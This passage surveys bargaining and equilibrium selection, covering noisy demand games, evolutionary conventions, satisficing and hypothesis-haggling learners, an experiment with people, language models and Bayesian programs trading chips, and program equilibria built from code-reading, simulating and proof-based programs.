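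Van Essen offers a simpler model in which the result does hold. An intermediary reports the bid and the asking price, each with an error that is equally likely to take any value from −z to z. If the two sides trade, the buyer pays the reported bid and the seller receives the reported asking price. If the item is worth 100 dollars to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and z is 2 dollars, then in the only equilibrium with trade the seller asks for 48.16 dollars and the buyer bids 51.84. Because of the gap between these prices, the deal fails only about once in 300 attempts. As z approaches zero, both prices approach 50 dollars.

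Uniform errors are harmless here because a clash occurs only when both errors are unfavorable at once, so the risk of a clash increases gradually. Equilibria without trade also survive, such as one in which the seller asks for 102 dollars and the buyer bids −2.

Van Essen presents the 50-dollar limit as support for Nash's solution. But both of his traders care only about expected dollars, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and equal gains in dollars also give 50 each. His theorem shows that small errors can select one division from many. To show that small errors select Nash's division in particular, he would need traders with different attitudes to risk, like the players in the 100-dollar example.

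### How a custom takes hold and gives way

Players in both of these models know the exact probability of each error and use it to calculate an equilibrium. Peyton Young's 1993 evolutionary model of bargaining works with much simpler agents.

1. There are two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, one member of each meets the other to play the demand game.
2. Before making a demand, each looks at a random sample of the demands that the other population has made recently.
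3. Each then usually makes the demand that would have earned the most, on average, against that sample.
4. Occasionally, someone makes an arbitrary demand by mistake.

If everyone has asked for 50 dollars for long enough, every sample of past demands contains only 50s, so everyone asks for 50 again, and the division is a convention. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Wallace and Young 2015) describes an equilibrium in this setting as a rest point of the population's behaviour rather than a form of consistency between beliefs and strategies. Players can guess what the other side will demand from past demands, which they could not do by reasoning alone. Without mistakes, every division that gives both sides something is a possible convention.

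Mistakes make some conventions easier to leave than others. Suppose people bargain in whole dollars and the convention is 50:50. If a few members of population 1 ask for 51 by mistake, a member of population 2 may see several of these demands in one sample. Asking for 50 would have failed against each of them, but asking for 49 would have succeeded against every demand in the sample. Asking for 49 instead of 50 lowers that member's utility by about 1 per cent, so it becomes the better choice once demands for 51 make up slightly more than 1 per cent of the sample. If enough members of population 2 draw such samples, their demands for 49 fill the record, population 1 learns to ask for 51, and the convention shifts to 51:49.

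| Convention | Greedy demands that make player 1 give in | Greedy demands that make player 2 give in |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 2.00% of the sample | 1.01% |
| 60:40 | 1.67% | 1.26% |
| 67:33 | 1.49% | 1.53% |
| 80:20 | 1.25% | 2.53% |

Mistakes in the other direction matter much less, because at 50:50 player 1 would ask for more only after seeing unusually low demands in more than half the sample.

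When both populations use samples of equal size, the hardest convention to dislodge is 67:33, the whole-dollar division closest to Nash's solution. With samples of 1,000, dislodging it takes 15 greedy demands, while dislodging an even split takes only 11. If each such mistake has probability ε, the chances of dislodging the two conventions are roughly proportional to ε¹⁵ and ε¹¹. Halving ε therefore makes a departure from 67:33 about sixteen times rarer relative to a departure from an even split.

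Mistakes allow the populations to reach any convention from any other, so over a long enough period they spend a definite fraction of their time at each. Theorists call a convention stochastically stable if that fraction does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. In Young's model, with very small units of money and large samples, the stable convention maximises u1^k1 × u2^k2, where k1 and k2 are the sample sizes of the two populations.

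Equal samples thus give player 1 about 66.7 dollars. If population 1 looks at twice as many past demands as population 2, player 1 gets 80. With samples of 1,000 and 500, it takes 15 greedy demands to make player 1 give in at 67:33, but only 8 to make player 2 give in. At 80:20, it takes 13 to make either player give in. The population with larger samples does better because a few odd demands affect it less.

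Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. This foresight helps them in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed about past demands, Nash's solution remains the only long-run outcome.

A population that starts with an even split may take a very long time to reach the predicted long-run division, because it must wait for 11 mistakes of the right kind to turn up in one sample, and then for many such moves to follow. Rarer mistakes make the prediction more precise but also lengthen the wait. An observer who finds a custom of equal division may therefore learn more from its history than from the utilities of the people who follow it.

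### Greedy mistakes and costly ones

Young assumed that every mistaken demand is equally likely. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, compare this with two other assumptions. People may deviate intentionally, asking for more than their best reply but never for less, as if testing whether they could get more. They may also follow the logit rule, under which the chance of a choice is proportional to exp(payoff/η), so mistakes that reduce their payoff more are less likely. Mistakes disappear as η approaches zero.

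Their own results concern the contract game, in which two players receive their shares only if they name the same division. Asking for too little therefore fails as surely as asking for too much. They also report earlier findings on the demand game.

| Possible mistakes | Likelihood | Contract game | Player 1's dollars in the contract game | Demand game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any demand | All equal | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | Nash |
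| Only larger demands | All equal | Nash | 66.7 | Nash |
| Any demand | Costly ones rarer | A new "logit" solution | 56.2 | Nash |
| Only larger demands | Costly ones rarer | Equal gains | 9.5 | A new solution, more equal than Nash's |

At the Kalai and Smorodinsky convention of 61.8:38.2, player 1 would switch to claiming the full 100 dollars if 38.2 per cent of the other population mistakenly conceded it, because the average payoff from that claim (0.382 × 100) would then equal the average payoff from the usual one (0.618 × 61.8). Player 2 would switch at the same percentage. At any other division, one side would switch at a lower percentage. In the demand game, player 1's usual demand would also succeed against those who conceded everything, so player 1 would have much less reason to switch.

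If people make only greedy mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more, how long a convention lasts depends mostly on the player most likely to deviate. In the contract game, a player who deviates alone from a convention gets nothing and so loses their whole share. The player with the lowest payoff has the least to lose and is therefore the most likely to deviate, so the convention lasts longest when that payoff is as high as possible.

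Like equal gains, the new logit solution depends on the units of utility, and rescaling each player's utility to a maximum of 1 moves both solutions to 61.8 dollars. The dependence is less arbitrary here than for Kalai's axioms. Under the logit rule, multiplying a player's utility by ten makes that player's serious mistakes much rarer, so the units reflect how reliably each player avoids losses, which a researcher could observe. But that reliability gives no obvious reason to call the resulting division fair.

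Hwang and colleagues also ran experiments with the contract game. Subjects did not know what their opponents could earn, so concern for others and customs of fair division could not guide them. Subjects made costly deviations less often, and 83 per cent of all deviations could be interpreted as intentional. The experimenters think equal gains are the most likely long-run norm, but they could not run the game long enough to see a norm emerge.

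Their evidence may not carry over to the demand game. A player who asks for too little loses everything in the contract game but only a dollar or so in the demand game, so people might well make cautious mistakes more often there. That would favour Nash's solution, which is still selected in the demand game unless mistakes are both intentional and sensitive to cost. How people revise their demands also matters. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) shows that two versions of best-reply learning lead to different conditions for identifying a stable convention.

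### Mistakes that depend on the situation

In all of these models, a fixed rule links the chance of a mistake to the situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let that chance vary freely across states of the population. Their theorem covers any process with finitely many states in which mistakes make every state reachable and have less and less effect as they become rarer. They prove that for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, some choice of small, state-dependent mistake rates makes the population spend almost all its time in that outcome. In Young's model, these outcomes include every convention, however lopsided.

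Their example is a game with two actions. Two players earn 8 each if they both choose the first action and 6 each if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the second gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player will switch from the first action to the second if more than 40 per cent of the others use it, so it takes mistakes by about 40 per cent of the population to leave the better convention and about 60 per cent to leave the worse one. If mistakes are equally likely everywhere, the population ends up in the worse convention, with each player earning 6.

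Bergin and Lipman point out that people who already earn 8, the most the game offers, have little reason to experiment. If the mistake rate is ε near the worse convention and εᵃ near the better one, any a above 1.5 reverses the prediction in a large population. For example, if the rate is 1/100 near the worse convention, it would have to be below 1/1,000 near the better one.

The prediction changes only if the mistake rates fall at different speeds as ε approaches zero. If mistakes at the better convention were rarer by a constant factor, such as ten, the prediction would stay the same, because the number of mistakes required would still matter most. Bergin and Lipman give several reasons why the rates might fall at different speeds. For instance, computational errors are more likely in complex situations, and people experiment less as they gain experience. They do not claim that any particular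 pattern is correct, but they object that theorists had derived precise predictions from mistakes without a theory of why people make them.

Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull replied with such a theory in 1998. In their model, people can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, but care takes effort, so they are more careful where a mistake would lose them more. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who makes a mistake while everyone else follows the convention loses 4 at the better convention and 6 at the worse one. People are therefore more careful at the worse convention, which strengthens the original prediction instead of reversing it. Kolstad (2024) argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that this result comes from the assumption that people consider their losses when deciding how careful to be, not from the effort that care takes.

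That assumption is more plausible than rates chosen freely to produce a given outcome, and experiments support it to some extent. But it also rules out Young's equally likely mistakes. For bargaining, that leaves the logit results, which range from Nash's solution to equal gains, depending on the game and on whether people make mistakes only by asking for more. Experiments can help choose among these by showing which mistakes people make. They help less with Bergin and Lipman's theorem, which depends on how quickly different mistakes disappear as all of them become rare, because an experiment has to observe mistakes that people still make fairly often.

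## Learners that start high and lower their demands

In Young's model, a newcomer can look up what other people have demanded. Two players who bargain only with each other have no such record and must learn as they go. Bayesian learners, like Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz's programs, revise the probabilities they give to different models of the opponent. But when both players do this, each is trying to predict someone who is also learning. A cruder method is to start with a high demand and lower it when it fails. This avoids the problem and often ends in a nearly efficient deal.

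### Beliefs that leave room for the other player

Suppose Alice and Bob play the demand game for 100 dollars repeatedly. Alice is certain that Bob demands the same amount every time, but she doesn't know how much. But Bob is learning too, and his demands depend on hers. Alice has given his actual strategy a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. In 1993 Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

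Guaranteeing a grain of truth requires a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small set that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set is a version of the grim strategy that may also start defecting in a fixed round without provocation. A player who expects the other to defect from round 20 does best to defect from round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. Two learners who use this set either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

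*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if the set also includes strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, the best reply may lie outside it. Adding that reply changes what the players must consider, which can create further best replies. If Bob's reasoning is as complex as Alice's, neither can in general represent everything the other might do. Finding a large set that contains the best replies is the grain-of-truth problem.

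Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. A program could ask which of two moves it is more likely to make and then make the other, so any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle answers this question at random with equal chances, so both moves are equally likely. Players who share an oracle can consider every computable strategy as well as the best replies to their own beliefs. In a repeated game, they converge to an approximate equilibrium. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how close the approximation is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, describes the solution as purely theoretical.

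Even with an oracle, the division of the 100 dollars is undetermined, because every efficient division is an equilibrium of the demand game. Initial beliefs can determine which equilibrium the learners reach. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example with Bayesian agents that think the other agent may work the same way they do. Two such agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma if they initially consider this too unlikely, but can learn to cooperate if they consider it likely enough.

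### Settling for what is good enough

A player can also learn without a model of the opponent. One way is to satisfice, Herbert Simon's word for searching only until an option is good enough. A satisficing learner has an aspiration level α, the payoff it currently counts as good enough. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied such learners in games with two players and two actions each. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the method to more players and actions. In that version, the learner does two things after each round.

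1. If its payoff r was at least α, it repeats its action. Otherwise it chooses an action at random.
2. It replaces α with λα + (1 − λ)r, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

A payoff below the aspiration therefore lowers it, more slowly when λ is close to 1. The learner needs to know which actions it can take and what it earned, but not the rules of the game or what the other player did.

Suppose each player in the demand game demands their aspiration instead of trying random demands. Player 1's aspiration starts at 90 dollars and player 2's at 70. When the demands are incompatible, both players get nothing, so each player's aspiration falls by the fraction 1 − λ.

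| Rounds of clashes | Both fall by 10% | Total | Player 1 falls by 5%, player 2 by 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 70 | 160 | 90, 70 | 160 |
| 4 | 59.0, 45.9 | 105.0 | 73.3, 45.9 | 119.2 |
| 5 | 53.1, 41.3 | 94.5 (deal) | 69.6, 41.3 | 111.0 |
| 6 | | | 66.2, 37.2 | 103.4 |
| 7 | | | 62.9, 33.5 | 96.3 (deal) |

Player 1 gets almost 10 dollars more by conceding more slowly, but waits two more rounds. Some money goes unclaimed in both cases, because the last cut takes the total demanded below 100 dollars. Smaller cuts leave less unclaimed. If both aspirations fell by 1 per cent a round, the players would need 47 rounds but leave only about 24 cents.

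The agreement also depends on where the players start. In the earlier example, player 2's utility is the square root of the money. Suppose aspirations are measured in utility, and both players start by aspiring to the whole 100 dollars and lower their aspirations by the same small percentage each round. Both then always aspire to the same fraction of their maximum utility, which is Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition, so they agree at about 61.8 dollars for player 1 and 38.2 for player 2. If they start at 90 and 70 dollars instead, they agree at about 64.3 and 35.7. The players reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky division without any appeal to fairness, but only if they are equally ambitious at the start and equally quick to concede.

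### Slow learners and nearly efficient outcomes

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the full rule, with random choices, in a game where each player divides units of a resource between a private goal and a common one. In one two-player version, each player gets 1 if both give everything to the common goal and 0 if both give nothing. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver gets −0.25 and the other gets 1.25. Giving nothing is always better for the individual, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

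The learners started with aspirations between 1.5 and 2, so at first no outcome could satisfy them. As their aspirations fell, one player could be satisfied with exploiting the other, but the exploited player kept changing actions, which soon ended the exploitation. Once both happened to give everything, both were satisfied and kept doing so. Pairs of slow learners usually ended at or near this outcome. Players using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly ended up giving nothing. The satisficing learners did worse in larger groups. With ten players and a moderate number of possible contributions, their average payoff fell towards 0.5.

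Crandall and Goodrich (2004) proved a more general result in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*. In a large class of repeated games, learners that start with high aspirations end up within a small distance ε of an efficient outcome, and raising λ can bring the probability of this as close to 1 as desired.

1. In one round, an aspiration changes by at most 1 − λ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Slow learners therefore spend many rounds with aspirations just below the efficient outcomes, when only nearly efficient outcomes can satisfy everyone.
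2. Two players who choose at random among m actions each will hit on any particular pair of actions with probability 1/m². Over enough rounds, they are very unlikely to miss a pair that would satisfy both.

With two actions each, players choosing at random have a 99 per cent chance of finding the right pair within 17 rounds. The demand game in whole dollars has 101 possible demands for each player, or 10,201 pairs, so the same chance requires about 47,000 rounds. To stay within five dollars of an efficient division for that long, the players could lower their aspirations by at most about a hundredth of a cent a round. A rule that takes almost no computation may therefore need a very large number of rounds, although this is a worst case, and Crandall and Goodrich found that learners usually do much better than their bound.

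The theorem does not cover every game. In an example from *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008), player 1 has a safe action that gives it 3 whatever player 2 does. Another pair of actions would give 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If player 1's aspiration falls to 3 while player 2's is still above 3, player 1 may try the safe action and never switch. Player 2 then gets at most 2, so both are worse off than they could have been. A bargainer could make the same mistake by taking a safe outside option before finding the better deal.

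Occasionally raising the aspirations of satisfied players makes them search again. Karandikar and colleagues showed that with slow updating and rare disturbances of this kind, two players in the games they studied cooperate most of the time. In 2004, Crandall and Goodrich tried a similar rule on a game with two efficient outcomes, one paying the players 3 and 4 and the other 4 and 3. The learners settled on each outcome half the time.

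In games that treat the two players differently, Crandall and Goodrich expect the player who earns more while searching to do better. They say this player has the stronger position, and they call outcomes "fair" when they reflect such differences in bargaining power. The whole-dollar demand game treats both players alike. Random demands earn each player about 17 dollars a round, so neither has this advantage.

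A satisficing learner also adapts to an opponent who refuses to adapt. Stimpson and Goodrich count this as a strength in their social dilemma, because a slow learner facing players who never contribute will very probably stop contributing too. In the demand game it is a weakness, because if player 2 demands 90 dollars in every round, player 1's aspiration falls until 10 dollars is good enough. Crandall and Goodrich's 2008 paper calls a learner secure if its long-run average is close to the best payoff it can guarantee itself with a single action. Security in this sense doesn't protect player 1, since any positive demand can fail and the guaranteed payoff is therefore zero.

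A cunning opponent can do even more damage in some games. It lets the learner earn well, which raises the learner's aspiration, and then exploits the random search that follows when payoffs drop. Crandall and Goodrich propose a modified rule that is provably secure against this, but the modified rule still could not stop a stubborn opponent from keeping 90 of the 100 dollars.

### Haggling over hypotheses

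*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an online essay, proposes a learner whose hypotheses about its opponent can be vague. In infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can leave open a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that the hypothesis allows. Alice might suppose, for example, that if she keeps demanding 60 dollars, Bob will never demand more than 40. This belief can be true and useful even if Bob's reasoning is too complex for her to model completely.

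The proposed agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and repeats three steps.

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience has contradicted.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest payoff, assuming the worst about whatever they leave open.
3. It picks one of these at random, weighted by its initial probabilities, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis until something contradicts it.

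The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. Similarly, Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz's programs always include a random opponent.

The essay proves that if any hypothesis on the list is true, a sufficiently patient agent will in the long run do about as well as that hypothesis predicts, or better. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to the starting point of a hypothesis. This rules out opponents who punish a single mistake forever, since an agent that tested an optimistic hypothesis against such an opponent could permanently lose its chance of a good outcome.

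When two such agents meet, both begin with hypotheses under which the other gives way. These fail, and the agents move on to more modest ones. The essay argues that two-player games will typically end in an efficient outcome, because the agents lower their demands only until their hypotheses are compatible. However, under many of these hypotheses, the other player cooperates only after the agent has made a particular sequence of moves, which the essay calls a password, so both agents have to finish their passwords at the same time. The essay expects this to happen if they have enough passwords of different lengths to try.

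The essay presents this part of the argument as an informal sketch. It covers only a toy model without hypotheses about chance, and its claims about where two agents end up are conjectures. One conjecture allows an exception in which an agent gets only the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. Efficiency is even less likely with more players. For example, two of three players may stop haggling once they reach demands they can secure together, even when another outcome would have been better for the group.

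Here too, efficiency does not determine the division. Suppose that every failed hypothesis takes one round, and ignore the problem of timing. Player 1 starts by hoping for 90 dollars and player 2 for 70. If each has one hypothesis for every whole-dollar amount, they meet after 30 rounds at 60 and 40. If player 1 instead has two for each amount, it comes down half as fast, and they meet after 40 rounds at 70 and 30. An agent with many ambitious hypotheses thus has the same advantage as a satisficing learner with a high λ. Agents that give more probability to simpler hypotheses are also more likely to settle on a simple outcome, such as an even split, than on a complicated one.

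### Experiments with people and programs

Bargainers in a laboratory start with expectations. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Kim (2002), in *Satisficing and fairness in ultimatum bargaining game experiments*, fitted a model of aspirations to experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues published in 1991. The model was consistent with between 77.7 and 96.7 per cent of the observed behaviour. But Kim takes the players' initial aspirations as given, so the good fit does not explain why people started where they did.

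An experimenter can influence the starting point by training people before they bargain. In 1993, Ken Binmore and colleagues trained people towards different focal points, which are divisions that stand out as natural to expect. Comparing groups with different training in the same game separates the effect of history from that of the payoffs.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared different kinds of bargainers rather than bargainers with different histories. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language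 models and with groups of Bayesian programs written for this game. The language models were the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The Bayesian programs achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent and people 59. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved between 42 and 45 per cent in all versions of the game. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

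The Bayesian programs succeeded partly because of who else was in their groups. Each program assumed that the others would accept any trade that immediately benefited them, and inferred from their answers how they valued the chips. This assumption was correct because all the programs in a group did accept such trades, so their beliefs had a grain of truth by design. People sometimes refuse profitable offers that they consider unfair, which would mislead a program that treated every refusal as information about values. Qian and colleagues could not observe this because they never mixed people, language models and Bayesian programs in one group.

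The experiment also provides little evidence about how past play determines the division. Each person played two games, but experience in the first had very little effect on the second. The results don't show how newer language models would bargain either. Qian and colleagues tried two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

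## Delegating the bargain to programs that read each other

The Bayesian programs in that experiment had to predict how the others in their group would respond. A program that can read the others' code has less to predict, and its owner can use it to make threats and promises that the other side can check. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this idea, using the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read.

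In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other programs and outputs an action in the original game, and the players get the payoffs from those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by switching to a different program while the others stay the same. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Rubinstein had described similar games before Tennenholtz named the idea.

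### Programs that look for a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats as traditional, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Submitting two copies is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

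Tennenholtz generalized this example into a folk theorem. Players can write any joint plan into their common program, along with a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. A program equilibrium can therefore produce any average payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. The first would average 1.8 and the second 3.8, and the first would have no reason to switch because any other program would earn at most 1.

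In the demand game for 100 dollars, a player who demands everything can leave the other with nothing, so the theorem excludes almost no outcome. Every efficient division is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Program games add wasteful equilibria, such as one in which each player takes 20 dollars and 60 go unclaimed. In the ordinary game, either player would demand 80 instead. But if both submit a program that demands 20 when facing a copy of itself and 100 otherwise, a player who switches to a program that demands 80 gets nothing.

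Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which ensures that they finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allowed general programs and reduced the players' payoffs the longer their programs ran. Fortnow still obtained a folk theorem, so discounting payoffs for running time does not by itself solve the problem of too many equilibria.

The copy-checking equilibrium also breaks easily. Two programs that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one contains an extra space or comment, or if one says "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Looser checks are easy to abuse. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembers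 it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

### Stopping a simulation at random

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. It could run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that did this would get stuck in the same infinite regress as Binmore's simulating machines.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress with a random choice. His program does one of two things each time it runs.

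1. With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops at each run with probability ε. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A chain lasts 1/ε runs on average. At ε = 0.1 that is ten runs, and about one chain in a hundred is longer than 44. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, but here the rounds are simulated and each player acts only once.

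A small ε makes the chain of simulations long, but a large ε lets the other player exploit the program. Suppose player 2 submits Oesterheld's program and player 1 submits one that defects with probability q whenever it runs. Player 1's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game, so q is the same in both.

1. Player 2's program defects only if it runs player 1's program and sees it defect. The probability of this is r = (1 − ε)q.
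2. With the payoffs above, player 1 gets 3(1 − q)(1 − r) + 5q(1 − r) + qr on average, which simplifies to 3 + 2q − 3r − qr.
3. Replacing r with (1 − ε)q gives 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the last two terms can be positive, so player 1 cannot get more than 3, the payoff from cooperation. If ε is above 1/3, the middle term is positive and outweighs the last one when q is small. Both players using the program is therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3.

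Checking only against a player who always defects would give the wrong answer. That player gets 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε exceeds 1/2. At ε = 0.4, constant defection earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns 3.017. An occasional defector usually gets 5 for defecting because the other player rarely defects at the same time, while a constant defector often gets 1.

The bound depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the squared term disappears and ε can be as high as 2/3, the figure given in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). With a payoff of 5, a safe chain must average at least three runs. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises the long run times, but two programs of this kind need not carry out the whole chain. Oesterheld suggests in the interview that a clever compiler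 could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and compute the result directly.

### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also try to prove how its opponent will act. Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The simplest cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though they seem bound to defect because each waits for a proof about the other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and that without a hint all of them got it wrong at first.

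1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This much follows from the text of the programs, so it is possible to prove that "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. P therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

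The argument does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. Oesterheld points out that two copies of a program that looks for a proof of defection, and defects if it finds one, will defect for the same reason. The programmer therefore has to choose which outcome the programs will try to prove and then carry out.

Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of the proofs. No computer could run such a program, because no procedure can tell in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, two copies find no proof and defect. He proves that they cooperate once k is large enough. He proves the same for two programs with different limits and different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. With large enough limits, these programs therefore reach the same outcome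 as ideal reasoners. Critch's proof covers only this kind of program, and in a note added in 2021, Barasz and colleagues say that bounded versions of their own results have yet to be proved.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since specified a proof system for bounded programs and checked their results by computer. They also show what happens when Critch's program meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Swapping the names of the two moves turns each program into the other. If Critch's program found a proof that the mirror program cooperates, the swap would turn that proof into a proof that Critch's program defects. But Critch's program cooperates when it finds a proof, so no such proof can exist. The same argument applies to the mirror program. Neither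 program finds a proof, so Critch's program defects and the mirror program cooperates, which gives the mirror program the worst payoff in the game.

Simulating programs and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that his simulating program is an easy opponent for a proof-based one because it imitates whatever the proof-based program does. A proof that one cooperates is then nearly a proof that the other does too, and Löb's theorem completes the argument. He ignores limits on proof length, so a real proof-based program would need a high enough limit. The copy-checking program cooperates with neither kind.

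One exception is PrudentBot, a more cautious proof-based program designed to avoid cooperating with programs that would cooperate anyway. To do this, it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector with at least some probability θ. At ε = 0.1, Oesterheld's program defects against a constant defector only 90 per cent of the time. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot does not cooperate with it, and both players lose out.

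PrudentBot's caution is useful, since Oesterheld's program earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5 by defecting. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a fault, because an opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that first checks how the other player's program treats unconditional cooperators. The second would punish a program that exploits the first.

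### Three or more players

Proving things about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, but running one is easy. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) therefore asked which of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem are achievable by programs that simulate each other.

With more than two players, Oesterheld's original program may never halt. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, then at ε = 0.1 each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, those start 3.24, and so on. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra". Their equation for the probability of halting gives one in nine for this case.

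Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the hydra and is enough for some three-player games, but it fails when the punisher has to know who deviated first. In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 each either contribute, which gives all three players 3, or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can fine one of them 3 and give the money to the other. If both contribute and nobody is fined, everyone gets 6. A player who keeps the 8 while the other contributes gains 5. To deter that, player 1 must fine the deviator and the other player must stop contributing. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds no contribution, the simulation doesn't show whether player 2 deviated first or is only punishing player 3.

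The new program solves both problems by deciding in advance how deep its calculation will go.

1. It reads a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, once for each depth from 0 to T − 1. It sets the depth by handing over the same list with the first few numbers removed.
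4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own action accordingly.

Every simulation has a smaller depth than the program that started it, so the process stops. Player 1 can now see who was first to keep the money. The calculation is still enormous if the programs repeat work. With three players and T = 9, the average when ε = 0.1, a program would start 262,143 simulations. Only 27 of these are different, so a program that stores its results finishes quickly. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time without storage is infinite when ε is small, and that with storage it is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

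The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they all read the same list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show that if they do, essentially the whole folk theorem holds for any number of players. Any payoffs that the players could reach together, including by a joint lottery, are possible in equilibrium as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

If each program has its own private list, some equilibria disappear. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split of 9 each, whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

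Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time and acts the same way in every simulation within a single calculation. Each of the other two notices the defection at most three-quarters of the time. Because they use separate random numbers, they notice independently, and both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate earns 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two defect as a punishment instead, the first pirate still earns 10.66. If they shared a list of random numbers, they would notice on the same occasions and hire their lawyers together.

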